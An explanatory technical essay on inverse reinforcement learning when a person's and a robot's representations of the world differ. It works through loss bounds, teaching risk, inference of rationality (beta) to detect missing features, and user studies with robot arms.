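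Suppose γ is 0.9, R_max is 1 and Alice's construal differs from reality only at one door. In her construal, stepping into the doorway always leaves her where she is, but in reality it always takes her inside. The probability of each outcome differs by 1, so d is 2 and the loss is at most 0.9 × 1 × 2 / 0.01 = 180.

But no loss can come close to 180. The highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the lowest is −10, so two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20. The theorem is correct, but here it adds nothing to what the size of the rewards already implies. The same is true for any door when γ is 0.5 or more. Because d records only the largest difference, the theorem's limit is 180 whether the door leads to the bakery or to a broom cupboard.

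The theorem is more useful when two models of the world differ only slightly in their probabilities. If Alice thinks a bus is late 10% of the time and the true figure is 12%, d is 0.04 and the loss is at most 3.6. With these values of γ and R_max, the theorem improves on the obvious limit of 20 when d is below about 0.22, or when the probabilities are off by less than about 11 percentage points.

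Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. The support for this comes from an example that Viano and colleagues constructed, since an upper bound alone would still hold if the actual loss were zero. In the example, a demonstrator chooses between two actions, one of which should lead to a good place but sometimes leads to a bad one. In the learner's world, that action always works. The learner copies how often the demonstrator ended up in each place, so it sometimes chooses to go to the bad place. Its loss is γ · d / (1 − γ), or 18 when γ is 0.9 and d is 2.

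The bound is tight in the sense that the loss in the example, like the bound, is proportional to d. But that loss is only a tenth of the limit of 180. The example is better evidence of danger than the bound, because it shows that a mismatch can cause a loss of 18 out of a possible 20.

The theorem also describes a slightly different situation from Alice's. Viano and colleagues have in mind cases where the demonstrator's world really is different from the learner's, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations in a car with different handling. Alice has a false picture of the same world. This makes little difference for her, because she never tries a door and her path would be the same if the buildings really were locked. It matters more for the driver who ignores ice, because the driver will still slip on it.

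### A missing concept or a false belief

Alice's story may be about a false belief rather than a difference in concepts. Like the person who thinks a full cup is empty, she has the right concept and is wrong only about particular cases, and a sign saying "open" would correct her mistake. The mathematics also fits this reading, because Alice and the observer use the same list of places and actions and disagree only about where some of the actions lead. Any false belief about how the world works could take this form.

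The mazes support a different reading. The simulated walkers see the light and dark squares but ignore the distinction and treat every block as a single obstacle. Their mistakes are therefore systematic, because a walker who does not distinguish notches from walls will go around every block in every new maze. Someone with false beliefs about doors might instead be wrong about one and right about the next, and 20 doors allow over a million combinations of beliefs. The joint model assumes that walkers are consistent, since its only two construals are that the walker understands notches or doesn't. Rane and colleagues' other example, a person who stands in a bicycle lane because they don't distinguish it from the pavement, also fits this reading.

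A third possibility is that the walker has the concept but isn't using it, much as the person carrying the coffee cup neglected the laptop. The theory of construals was designed for cases like this, and the judges' instructions described the walkers this way. The wording of the story also shifted toward this reading between 2023, when Alice could have cut through the buildings if only she "knew" they were unlocked, and 2024, when "knew" became "noticed".

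Alice's story is best read as a case of false belief, and the mazes as a case of ontology mismatch. The maze walkers don't distinguish notches from walls, at least while planning, and this changes what their paths seem to show. The inference works the same way in both cases, but the remedies differ. Telling Alice about one door corrects one belief, while a walker who has never distinguished notches from walls needs to learn what a notch looks like and can then find the others.

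Either way, a robot that has inferred both Alice's preference and her construal should keep the preference, plan with its own, more accurate map, and go through the unlocked building to the bakery. It should not copy her simplification, because she would care about the unlocked buildings if she knew of them. In contrast, when someone puts away mugs without regard to colour, ignoring colour is part of what they want.

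### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

If an observer can explain behaviour by mistakes as well as by wishes, many different wishes can fit the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone places no restriction on what a person wants. The paper divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

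Observing the person more does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. The problem is therefore worse than the laptop and vase ambiguity, which the learner could resolve by moving the vase.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out contrived ones, such as a planner that ignores its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, the contrived explanations are among the simplest. In one, Alice wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, because any complete explanation can be used to generate the behaviour.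 Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation would be longer, because it would also have to specify the nature and strength of each of her biases.

Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse Alice's preferences in the correct account and replace her planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever preferences it is given, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is only a few symbols longer. In the example with three neighbourhoods, an observer might consider it equally likely that Alice pursues what she likes or what she dislikes. Every explanation in which she prefers the bakery would then have an equally probable counterpart in which she prefers fast food, and the 83% would fall to exactly 50%.

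Armstrong and Mindermann's reply to their own result starts from the fact that nobody takes the reversed Alice seriously. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Behaviour and simplicity alone cannot produce that agreement, so people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A machine that had them too could infer the rest from behaviour. The judges in the maze study received one explicitly in their instructions, that each walker always picks the preferred goal if it seems accessible.

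This is a good reply to the claim that inferring wishes is impossible. Word learning depends on prior assumptions too. But the data will not reveal a wrong assumption. Suppose another walker, Ben, knows that the buildings are unlocked but thinks it rude to walk through them. His paths are identical to Alice's. The joint model has no reward for good manners, so it would conclude that he hadn't noticed the doors. This is the opposite of ordinary IRL's error, which is to mistake Alice's ignorance for a preference. A robot acting for Ben on the joint model's conclusion would walk through the buildings, which he considers rude.

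A system can learn better assumptions from people whose wishes are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward functions, so that it learns how people's actions, including their mistakes, relate to their goals. On simulated robot tasks, the model inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method requires new behaviour to resemble the training examples, and someone has to establish those examples' correct rewards by other means.

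### Changing the belief and keeping the goal

A simpler way to distinguish Alice from Ben is to tell them that the buildings are unlocked and watch again. Alice will go to the bakery, and Ben will still walk around. This method also assumes that the information changes their beliefs and not their wishes, but that is a much weaker assumption.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised experiment of this kind with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. All had the same goal, but half read that the ground was stable and half that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn by watching what the ground was really like. They then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the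 edge, and gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to interrupt the elf's plan.

People who read that the ground was stable rated the risk lower, by 1.3 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass and 0.9 when they showed ice. Those who saw less risk gave feedback closer to the best routes for stable ground. On average, the change in perceived risk accounted for a shift of 0.46 standard deviations in the feedback, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.65. A system that assumed everyone shared its knowledge of the ground would have mistaken this shift for a difference in what people wanted.

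The effect did not differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so a designer cannot expect to avoid the problem by asking for comparisons or corrections. The experiment did not test demonstrations in the same way. Participants drew a baseline set of routes before reading about the ground, and Shaheen and colleagues left a final set out of the analysis.

The experiment concerns beliefs rather than concepts, since everyone involved had the concept of slippery ground. It does not test a remedy, although methods already exist for inferring a person's goals and mistaken beliefs together. Shaheen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Ze Gong and Yu Zhang, who found that a learner that ignores mistaken beliefs can infer the opposite of what the person prefers.

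A system could also ask people directly how they think the world works, as the experimenters did. Their results suggest this would only partly help. The text about the ground also affected feedback in ways the risk ratings did not capture, perhaps because one rating is a crude measure of a belief, or because some participants did what they thought the text was hinting at. In either case, a system that relied on the ratings would misjudge what people wanted.

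## Teaching a learner that sees one feature in five

Alice's observer knew more about the city than she did, but a machine can also perceive less than its teacher. A human driver may notice that a cyclist looks unsteady, while the car learning from that driver has only readings from cameras and distance sensors. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) work out how badly such a learner can do even when it copies its teacher perfectly as far as it can tell. They also ask which missing features the teacher should supply first.

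### A perfect lesson and its mirror image

Their example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step, without leaving the row. The true reward depends on five features, one per cell, each equal to 1 when the learner is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The learner can find its way along the row, but it can use only the third feature, which indicates whether it is in the middle cell, to infer what the teacher wants.

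The best policy (a rule that gives a move for every cell) is to go right and then alternate between the two rightmost cells. The learner, like Abbeel and Ng's, looks for a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstration. Here that means spending the same amount of time in the middle cell, with later steps counting for less. Going left and alternating between the two leftmost cells matches the demonstration equally well, because the row is symmetrical. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy earns 6.2 on average and its mirror image earns −6.2, the worst result possible. More demonstrations of the best policy would not help the learner choose between the two.

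A demonstration that earns less improves the worst case. Suppose the teacher goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells, which earns 2.1. Among policies without random moves, only one other matches this demonstration. It alternates between the second and third cells and earns −2.1. The worst case therefore improves from −6.2 to −2.1, but the best case falls from 6.2 to 2.1. A learner that chose between the matching policies with equal probability would average zero after either demonstration, so the second is better only for a teacher who cares mainly about the worst case.

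### The part of the reward that the learner cannot see

Haug and colleagues describe the learner's view as a matrix A, which converts the true features into the learner's:

phi_R(s) = A phi_H(s).

In the example, A is the single row (0 0 1 0 0), which picks out the third feature. The true weights, theta, are the five rewards divided by 1.58 so that the vector has length 1, which gives roughly (−0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.63). The teaching risk is then

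ρ(A) = the largest value of theta · v, for any v with A v = 0 and length at most 1.

Each v is a change in the feature totals that the learner cannot detect, and theta · v is how much that change matters to the teacher. The largest value of theta · v equals the length of the part of theta that A maps to zero. When every cell has its own feature, that length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of theta for the features the learner cannot see.

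The squares of the five entries are 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. At the start the learner sees only the entry that is zero, so the risk is √1 = 1, the maximum. Teaching it the fifth cell's feature removes 0.4 from the sum under the root and lowers the risk to √0.6, or 0.775. Teaching it the first cell's feature as well lowers the risk to √0.2, or 0.447.

Which features the learner sees matters more than how many. A single sensor that measured how far right of the centre the learner was would cut the risk from 1 to 0, because the reward rises evenly from left to right. Haug and colleagues point out that a teacher who could add any feature could add the reward itself. They therefore assume a fixed list of teachable features, such as the sensors an engineer can afford to install.

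### What a low risk guarantees

Let μ_T and μ_L be the teacher's and learner's average feature totals, with later steps discounted. Theorem 1 concerns a learner that has nearly matched its teacher in its own view, so that A(μ_T − μ_L) has length less than ε. The difference between their true rewards is then limited:

|theta · (μ_T − μ_L)| < ε / σ(A) + ρ(A) · D.

D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. σ(A), which is 1 in the example, is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference lying entirely in the directions the learner can see. Better copying reduces the first term, which comes from imperfect copying, but not the second, which comes from what the learner cannot see.

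With a discount factor of 0.9, D is 8.30 in the five-cell row. The table compares the theorem's limit with the largest true gap that can remain after the learner matches a perfect demonstration exactly. The gaps are measured in the scaled reward, so the difference of 12.4 between the best policy and its mirror image becomes 7.85.

| Cells whose features the learner sees | Teaching risk | Theorem's limit | Largest true gap |
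|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1 | 8.30 | 7.85 |
| Third and fifth | 0.775 | 6.43 | 0 |
| Third, fifth and first | 0.447 | 3.71 | 0 |

The limit is nearly exact at first but far too pessimistic afterwards. The best policy spends more time in the fifth cell than any other policy, so a learner that can see that cell has to copy the best policy to match that time. The cautious demonstration is still ambiguous, because neither it nor its mirror image returns to the fifth cell after the start. The perfect demonstration is therefore safer once the learner can see the fifth cell.

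Proposition 1 states that if ρ(A) > 0, the truly best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent, that is, every reward of the form w · A phi_H(s). (The trivial exception is w = 0, which makes every policy optimal.) A perfect demonstration would therefore always look flawed to such a learner, which could then notice that its view is incomplete. This would help methods that detect a missing feature from how poorly the known ones explain a person's behaviour.

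But the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. With finitely many cells and moves, the set has flat faces and corners, and the conclusion can fail. In the second row of the table, the risk is 0.775, yet the best policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the fifth cell and 0 elsewhere. The learner can represent that reward, so it would detect nothing unusual. A second theorem, whose proof does not rely on a smooth boundary, shows that when the risk is small, the best policy is close to optimal under at least one reward that the learner can represent.

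### Choosing the next feature

The teaching algorithm works in rounds. In each round, the teacher picks the listed feature that would lower the risk most. The learner adds it to its view, then trains a new policy to match the demonstrations.

Haug and colleagues first tested whether the risk predicts performance. They used 20-by-20 grids divided into 100 blocks, each with its own feature and a random reward, and gave learners random views with between 1 and 100 dimensions. Performance varied less from learner to learner as the risk fell, but many learners did well despite a fairly high risk, and the researchers describe their limit as "overly conservative in general". The risk also falls slowly as views gain dimensions. A random view with 50 dimensions misses about half of the squared length of theta, which leaves a risk of around 0.71.

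High-risk learners did better when later rewards counted for more. The researchers explain that a patient learner only needs to know of some rewarding place, even a distant one, while an impatient learner has to find a good place quickly.

They then compared ways of choosing features, in 100 random grids with 70 teachable features each. Greedily choosing whichever feature lowered the risk most worked consistently better than choosing at random. It did slightly worse than a third method, which simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature and picked the one that gave the best performance. But that method was very slow and required the teacher to know the learner's training algorithm, while the greedy method requires the teacher to know only what the learner can't see and what the true reward is. In smaller grids with a few very good and very bad blocks, the greedy method usually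 taught the feature of one of those blocks first.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the risk, which could mislead the greedy method. In the five-cell row, adding 10 makes the rewards 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11. This changes no decision, but it lowers the initial risk from 1 to 0.895. After teaching the fifth cell, the greedy method would teach the fourth instead of the first, because 10.5 is larger than 9. Subtracting the average reward before calculating the risk would fix this.

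### Comparing whole representations

Teaching risk concerns one reward. Bobu and colleagues propose a measure for the whole representation, based on four desiderata. A robot's representation should capture everything relevant to the task, leave out what is irrelevant, take little human effort to learn, and allow the robot to explain itself. Their formula is

alignment = − min_F Σ_s |F phi_R(s) − phi_H(s)|² − λ · dim(phi_R).

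The first term is the total error, over all situations, left by the matrix F that best recovers the person's features from the robot's. This error will be large if the robot misses something relevant. The second term adds a penalty of λ for every dimension of the robot's representation, which discourages irrelevant ones. Without it, a robot that kept every pixel of its camera image might score well. F must be linear so that the translation is easy to learn, since a more complicated one could take a great many labelled examples to fit. There is no separate term for explanation, which Bobu and colleagues argue takes little extra work, because a robot with a good translation can show people situations labelled in their own terms.

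The two measures are closely linked. Suppose the only human feature in the formula is the reward itself. In the five-cell row, the sum of squared errors is then 2.5 at the start, 1.5 after the learner gains the fifth cell's feature and 0.5 after it gains the first cell's. Dividing by 2.5 and taking square roots gives 1, 0.775 and 0.447, which are the teaching risks. The risk is zero exactly when theta is a combination of the rows of A, and the learner can then compute the reward as a weighted sum of its own features. (If the true features are redundant, such a sum can exist even when the risk is above zero.)

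With all five cell features as phi_H, the formula is more demanding. A learner with the middle-cell feature and the sensor for distance from the centre has no teaching risk, but its total error is still 3, compared with 5 for a learner that sees nothing. It can learn to go right, but if the teacher later wants it to stay near the second cell only, it cannot represent that goal. Teaching risk is therefore the better guide for a machine with one job, and the alignment measure is better for a machine that will have many.

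Bobu and colleagues applied their measure to data from earlier robot-arm studies in which the true features were known. Features that experts had taught one at a time were better aligned than raw observations, but the advantage shrank when the features were noisy, as they were when novices taught them in a simulator. The formula requires phi_H, which is unknown for a real person, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way to solve it.

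### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Both measures rely on linearity. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives an everyday case where linearity fails, a robot that should keep away from a hot stove but can pass freely over a cold one. Suppose the reward is −1 when the robot is near a hot stove and 0 otherwise. A learner with one feature for heat and another for nearness has all the relevant information, but the best-fitting weighted sum, even with a constant added, deducts 0.5 for being near the stove whether it is hot or cold.

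Forsey-Smerek and colleagues keep the weighted sum and change the features. They show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. A neural network learns from the answers how to reshape that feature, so that all distances from a cold stove count the same. In simulations, their method needed a tenth as many questions about preferences as a method that learned several tasks together. In a separate test, 12 people taught the robot their own preferences this way.

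Any reward becomes linear with suitable features. The five-cell row is an extreme case, since a separate feature for every cell can represent any reward. But a learner with such features can't apply what it learns about one cell to any other. Assuming a linear reward is therefore harmless only if someone has already found good features.

### A teacher who already knows the answer

The greedy method requires a teacher who knows the true features, their weights and the learner's view. An engineer could calculate the risk for a simulated task with a known reward, but an ordinary driver couldn't, because drivers can't state the weights.

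Language lets a person supply a feature without this knowledge. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose features that would explain the demonstrations, then uses IRL to find their weights. Lee and colleagues use a language model to make their three edits (adding, generalizing and masking features) in response to a complaint, such as a request not to spill coffee on a laptop. The model also writes the code that computes any new or broadened feature.

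This method scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven small navigation tests, where 0 is the worst path and 1 is the best. The earlier method, which can only add features, scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing one was too narrow. Twelve people who corrected a simulated arm also rated the newer method better at understanding their intent, but the researchers had chosen the preferences they were working towards, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The reward is still a weighted sum, and Lee and colleagues expect the language model's common sense to fail for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which the study did not test.

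A teacher may also be able to discover a learner's limits by watching it. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) study learners that avoid certain places, some of them close to the most valuable objects. Four such learners earned average rewards of 0.01 or less when the teacher ignored these restrictions and demonstrated the best policy, and between 1.30 and 7.20 when the teacher took the restrictions into account. In further tests, teachers who did not know the restrictions but adjusted each lesson to what the learner had just done did almost as well as one who knew them. However, the learners in these experiments had all the reward features, so the method has been shown to reveal what a learner will not do, but not what it cannot represent.

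A teacher who knows how the learner sees the material can teach as well as a much more expert one who does not. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, had machines teach categories to 480 people by choosing a few labelled examples from a grid, which the teacher and student saw in different arrangements. A teacher with no errors but an alignment of 0.3 with the student did about as well as one with 40% errors and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rate in the analysis rather than in the lessons. The pattern was also less clear when the categories ran in columns, which people did not seem to expect.

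### When the machine learns its own features

Haug and colleagues left nonlinear settings to future work. The closest later counterpart to their theorem comes from research on agents that learn general-purpose features before they receive a task. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error of one family of these agents, and the bound includes a term that disappears only if the reward is exactly linear in the learned features. Better training on the same features does not remove this term, just as it does not remove teaching risk.

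Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that a popular method of this kind needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of situation and action. A grid of 100 cells with four moves would need 400. With fewer, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the agent's estimates of how well it can do. This is less serious than it sounds, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 also multiplies any error by 1,000, and Haug and colleagues' scaling of theta rules out such multiplication. Still, no compact set of learned features can suit every reward, so designers have to decide which rewards matter.

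Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, do not assume that the reward is linear in the features. They study the reward models used to train chatbots, which convert an answer into learned features and then into a score. The score can be any function of those features. They split a model's avoidable error into two parts. One, much like teaching risk, comes from answers that the features fail to distinguish. The other comes from disagreement among the people who supply the judgements. If two-thirds of them prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, no set of scores can fit all three majorities. Richer features expose the part of this conflict that features too coarse to tell A from C would hide.

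In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features. But for a single teacher with a consistent reward, an extra feature never raises the teaching risk. Even with many teachers, a scoring function that can take any form need not depend on an extra feature, so adding one need not worsen the best achievable fit. The advantage of a medium number of features is therefore probably due to limited data or imperfect training.

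## Correcting a robot arm that has no feature for what the person wants

A teacher can use teaching risk to choose which feature to supply next, but only if they already know what the learner lacks. Someone with a robot in the kitchen usually doesn't know this, and pushes the arm when it does something wrong.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee at an angle, and a person pushes the arm to turn the cup upright. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its tilt, so it can only interpret the push as a correction to height. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows the result on a seven-joint arm. The robot kept changing the weight it put on height, and the cup's path wobbled up and down.

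The usual learning rule explains the wobble. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push and takes the bent path as an estimate of what the person wants. It then compares the feature totals of the two paths:

new theta = old theta − alpha · (Phi(bent path) − Phi(planned path)).

The weights measure cost instead of reward, so a larger weight on height keeps the cup lower. The constant alpha sets how much one push can change the weights. If a person turning the cup unintentionally lifts the robot's hand as well, the weight on height falls, and the robot carries the cup higher from then on. If the next twist unintentionally presses the hand down, the weight rises again.

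### Inferring beta along with the goal

Most methods fix in advance a constant, beta, that describes how reliably people choose well. Bobu and colleagues instead infer beta together with theta. If one of the robot's available goals makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, the best explanation is that goal with a high beta. If the behaviour looks poor under every available goal, the inferred beta is low for all of them. Bobu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the right goal is missing from the robot's hypothesis space, although a low beta literally means that the person is acting almost at random.

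A push leaves little time for computation, so they estimate beta with a shortcut. They assume that the person first decides what feature values the path should have and then looks for an easy way to produce them. Effort is the squared size of the torques that the person applies to the joints. The robot works out the least effort that would have changed its own features by the same amount, and compares this with the effort the person used:

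beta = k / (2 · lambda · (effort used − least effort needed)).

Here k is the number of joints and lambda is how much people dislike effort. With k = 7, lambda = 1 and a push with an effort of 4, beta is 7 if the least effort needed was 3.5, because nearly all of the push went into changing features that the robot has. If the least effort needed was 0.5, beta is 1, because most of the push did something that the robot's features don't measure, such as turning the cup.

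The formula gives the value of beta that makes the push most probable. As a function of beta, the probability of the push is roughly proportional to

beta^(k/2) · exp(−beta · lambda · wasted effort),

where the wasted effort is the difference in the formula above. Raising beta increases the first factor and shrinks the second, and the product is largest at the value given by the formula.

Whether a beta of 1 counts as low depends on lambda and on how clumsy people normally are. To set a baseline, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 people, knowing in each case whether the robot had the relevant feature. Beta was significantly higher when it did. They fitted one distribution to the betas from each of the two groups of pushes, which lets the robot convert any new beta into a probability that its features can explain the push. The robot then multiplies the usual update by roughly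 that probability, so it learns very little from a push that its features cannot explain.

This stops the robot from learning something false about the table, but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone could also stop and ask for clarification when beta is low.

### Tests on a real arm

The method also works with full demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide the arm from a cupboard shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights for these features, each with nine values of beta from 0.01 to 100.

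When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability spread almost evenly over all the goals and settled on the lowest values of beta, which is the warning the method should give in this case.

Two further tests were less successful. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Other people moved the cup straight past the laptop, and the robot was less confident when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

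In the other test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did have a feature for this. The feature adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path, so the ideal is to lower the cup immediately and then move it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration was therefore inconclusive, although 12 together gave a clear answer. This was arguably a small ontology mismatch too, since the robot's feature differed from people's concept of staying close to the table.

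A user study then compared the new method with a fixed beta. Twelve people corrected the arm in four tasks, two about height and two about the angle of the cup. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants saw the desired path beforehand, so they all had the same goal.

When the feature was missing, estimating beta brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001) and made its weights change less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly, so the caution did no detectable harm. In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not report that the robot completed or understood the task better, which makes sense because it still had no feature for what they wanted.

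### A wrong goal that fits

Perhaps the biggest limitation, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, is feature confusion, where a wrong goal fits well enough to keep beta high. This becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows, because a large space may always contain a goal that fits.

The robot from the first section that measured only path length would get no warning that it had learned the wrong goal. Bobu and colleagues give every theta a length of 1 so that values of beta are comparable. On that scale, a preference for long paths reproduces the person's 88% rate of detours exactly with a beta of 10, close to the beta of 11.2 for the person's true reward. If the designer had ruled out a preference for long paths, the best remaining beta would have been zero and the robot would have stopped to ask, so the less flexible robot is safer here.

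More varied demonstrations help. Suppose the same person also chooses between the same two paths on an empty table, as often as with the laptop there. With no laptop to avoid, the person takes the longer path only 27% of the time. A single weight on length now has to fit both situations, and the beta of the best fit falls from 10 to about 1.5. However, this works only if someone thinks to collect demonstrations without the laptop.

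A low beta is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that a feature is missing or that the noisily rational model describes this person badly, as it did the people who lowered the cup gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two. A low beta is a good reason to ask a question, but it doesn't show which feature, if any, is missing.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

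In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose that the robot ask for something more specific than more demonstrations. When beta falls below a threshold, their robot asks for feature traces, which are movements from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the robot's hand directly above the laptop and then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

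The person doesn't have to assign values to the feature, because the robot assumes only that it decreases along the trace. Every pair of points on the trace therefore provides a comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give 7,410. Another 90 comparisons pair starting points with each other and end points with each other, and label each pair as about equal in value. A small neural network learns a function that fits the comparisons while allowing for occasional errors. The robot adds this function to its list of features with a weight of zero, then uses the push it could not explain to update the weight.

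A demonstration shows both what matters and how much it matters, whereas a trace isolates one feature. Traces also cover places a good demonstration avoids, such as the space directly above the laptop.

The researchers compared traces with deep IRL, in which a neural network learns the reward from demonstrations without a complete list of features. In three tasks with one missing feature each, traces led to a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations contained more points. Twelve people then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic prevented them from using the real one. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. Rewards built on these novices' features were more accurate than those deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations, although an expert had provided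 the pushes that set the weights.

In all of these tests, Bobu and colleagues told people which feature to teach. The study therefore shows that people can convey a concept to a robot once they have it clearly in mind, but someone who just dislikes the way the arm moves may not have a clear concept to convey. The researchers mention comfort as a feature that people might not know how to teach.

The researchers also supplied part of the answer. When the network received both positions and rotations, it picked up accidental correlations, so they gave it only one or the other, depending on the feature. For an upright cup, they gave it rotations, which means they had already decided that the missing concept was about angles.

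The same approach can also build a whole list of features from nothing. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people teach each feature separately before giving any demonstrations. This usually worked better than deep IRL, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

### Asking which movements are alike

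People who can't isolate a feature may still be able to use it when comparing movements. In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), people see three movements of the arm and choose the two that are most alike. A network learns from their answers to give similar movements similar descriptions. For example, someone who cares only about distance from the laptop will call two paths alike if they keep a similar distance from it, even if they pass it on opposite sides.

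In simulation, the robot had to discover four features this way. On the simulated arm, where one movement takes 2,037 numbers to describe, 100 answers were too few to be useful. With 1,000 answers, the method was better than all the alternatives tested at recovering the features and learning new preferences. One alternative, training the network on simulated people's preferences between movements, often did worse than leaving the network random, perhaps because it learned features that merely correlated with those preferences.

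Ten people then each answered 100 questions about movements that differed in height and in distance from a laptop. The network trained on their pooled answers was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features. It was also better at learning individual preferences, including those of a person whose answers were left out of the training, so one group of people could teach features that a robot uses with someone else.

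The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, partly because the display showed three-dimensional movements on a flat screen. Some participants also found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. If one pair of movements matches in height and another matches in distance from the laptop, which pair is more similar depends on which feature matters more. Bobu and colleagues had hoped that questions about similarity would avoid this kind of judgement. They also concede that by explaining the two features beforehand, they had almost engineered the representation they were trying to measure.

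### Indifferent or busy

Even a robot with all the right features cannot tell whether the coffee carrier from the first section is indifferent to the laptop or just busy with the cup. The model of Merker and colleagues, with its separate beta for each feature, shows why:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ beta_i · theta_i · phi_i(trajectory)).

Only the product beta_i · theta_i affects the probability. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop (theta = 4) but is inattentive to it (beta = 0.1) behaves exactly like someone who hardly cares (theta = 0.1) but is very attentive (beta = 4), so more demonstrations of the same kind will never help the robot distinguish them.

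The robot can at least find out which features to ask about. If a person is controlling a feature, its value should be similar in every demonstration. Cups that pass the laptop at 24, 25 and 26 centimetres have a variance of 1, while cups that pass at 10, 25 and 40 centimetres have a variance of 225. A variance that is large for one feature may be small for another, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't optimise each feature and record the resulting variances. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible set of neglected features (16 sets if there are four features).

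The robot then names the feature in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations with this in mind. When it learns the weights, it assumes a high beta for distance to the laptop and a low beta for every other feature in the new demonstrations. It assumes the reverse for the old ones. If the person keeps a steady distance from the laptop in the new demonstrations, theta for that feature must be large. If the distance still varies even though the person is paying attention to it, theta is probably close to zero.

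In simulation, asking about the feature with suspicious variance recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested this kind of question with 12 people and a real arm. Each person gave new demonstrations after receiving no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after being told which feature the robot was uncertain about. The change in reward is on a scale from 0 for the worst available movement to 1 for the best.

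| Before the new demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Hearing the feature named | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative on reward, but the differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some people who preferred watching the robot said a path they could see was easier to repair.

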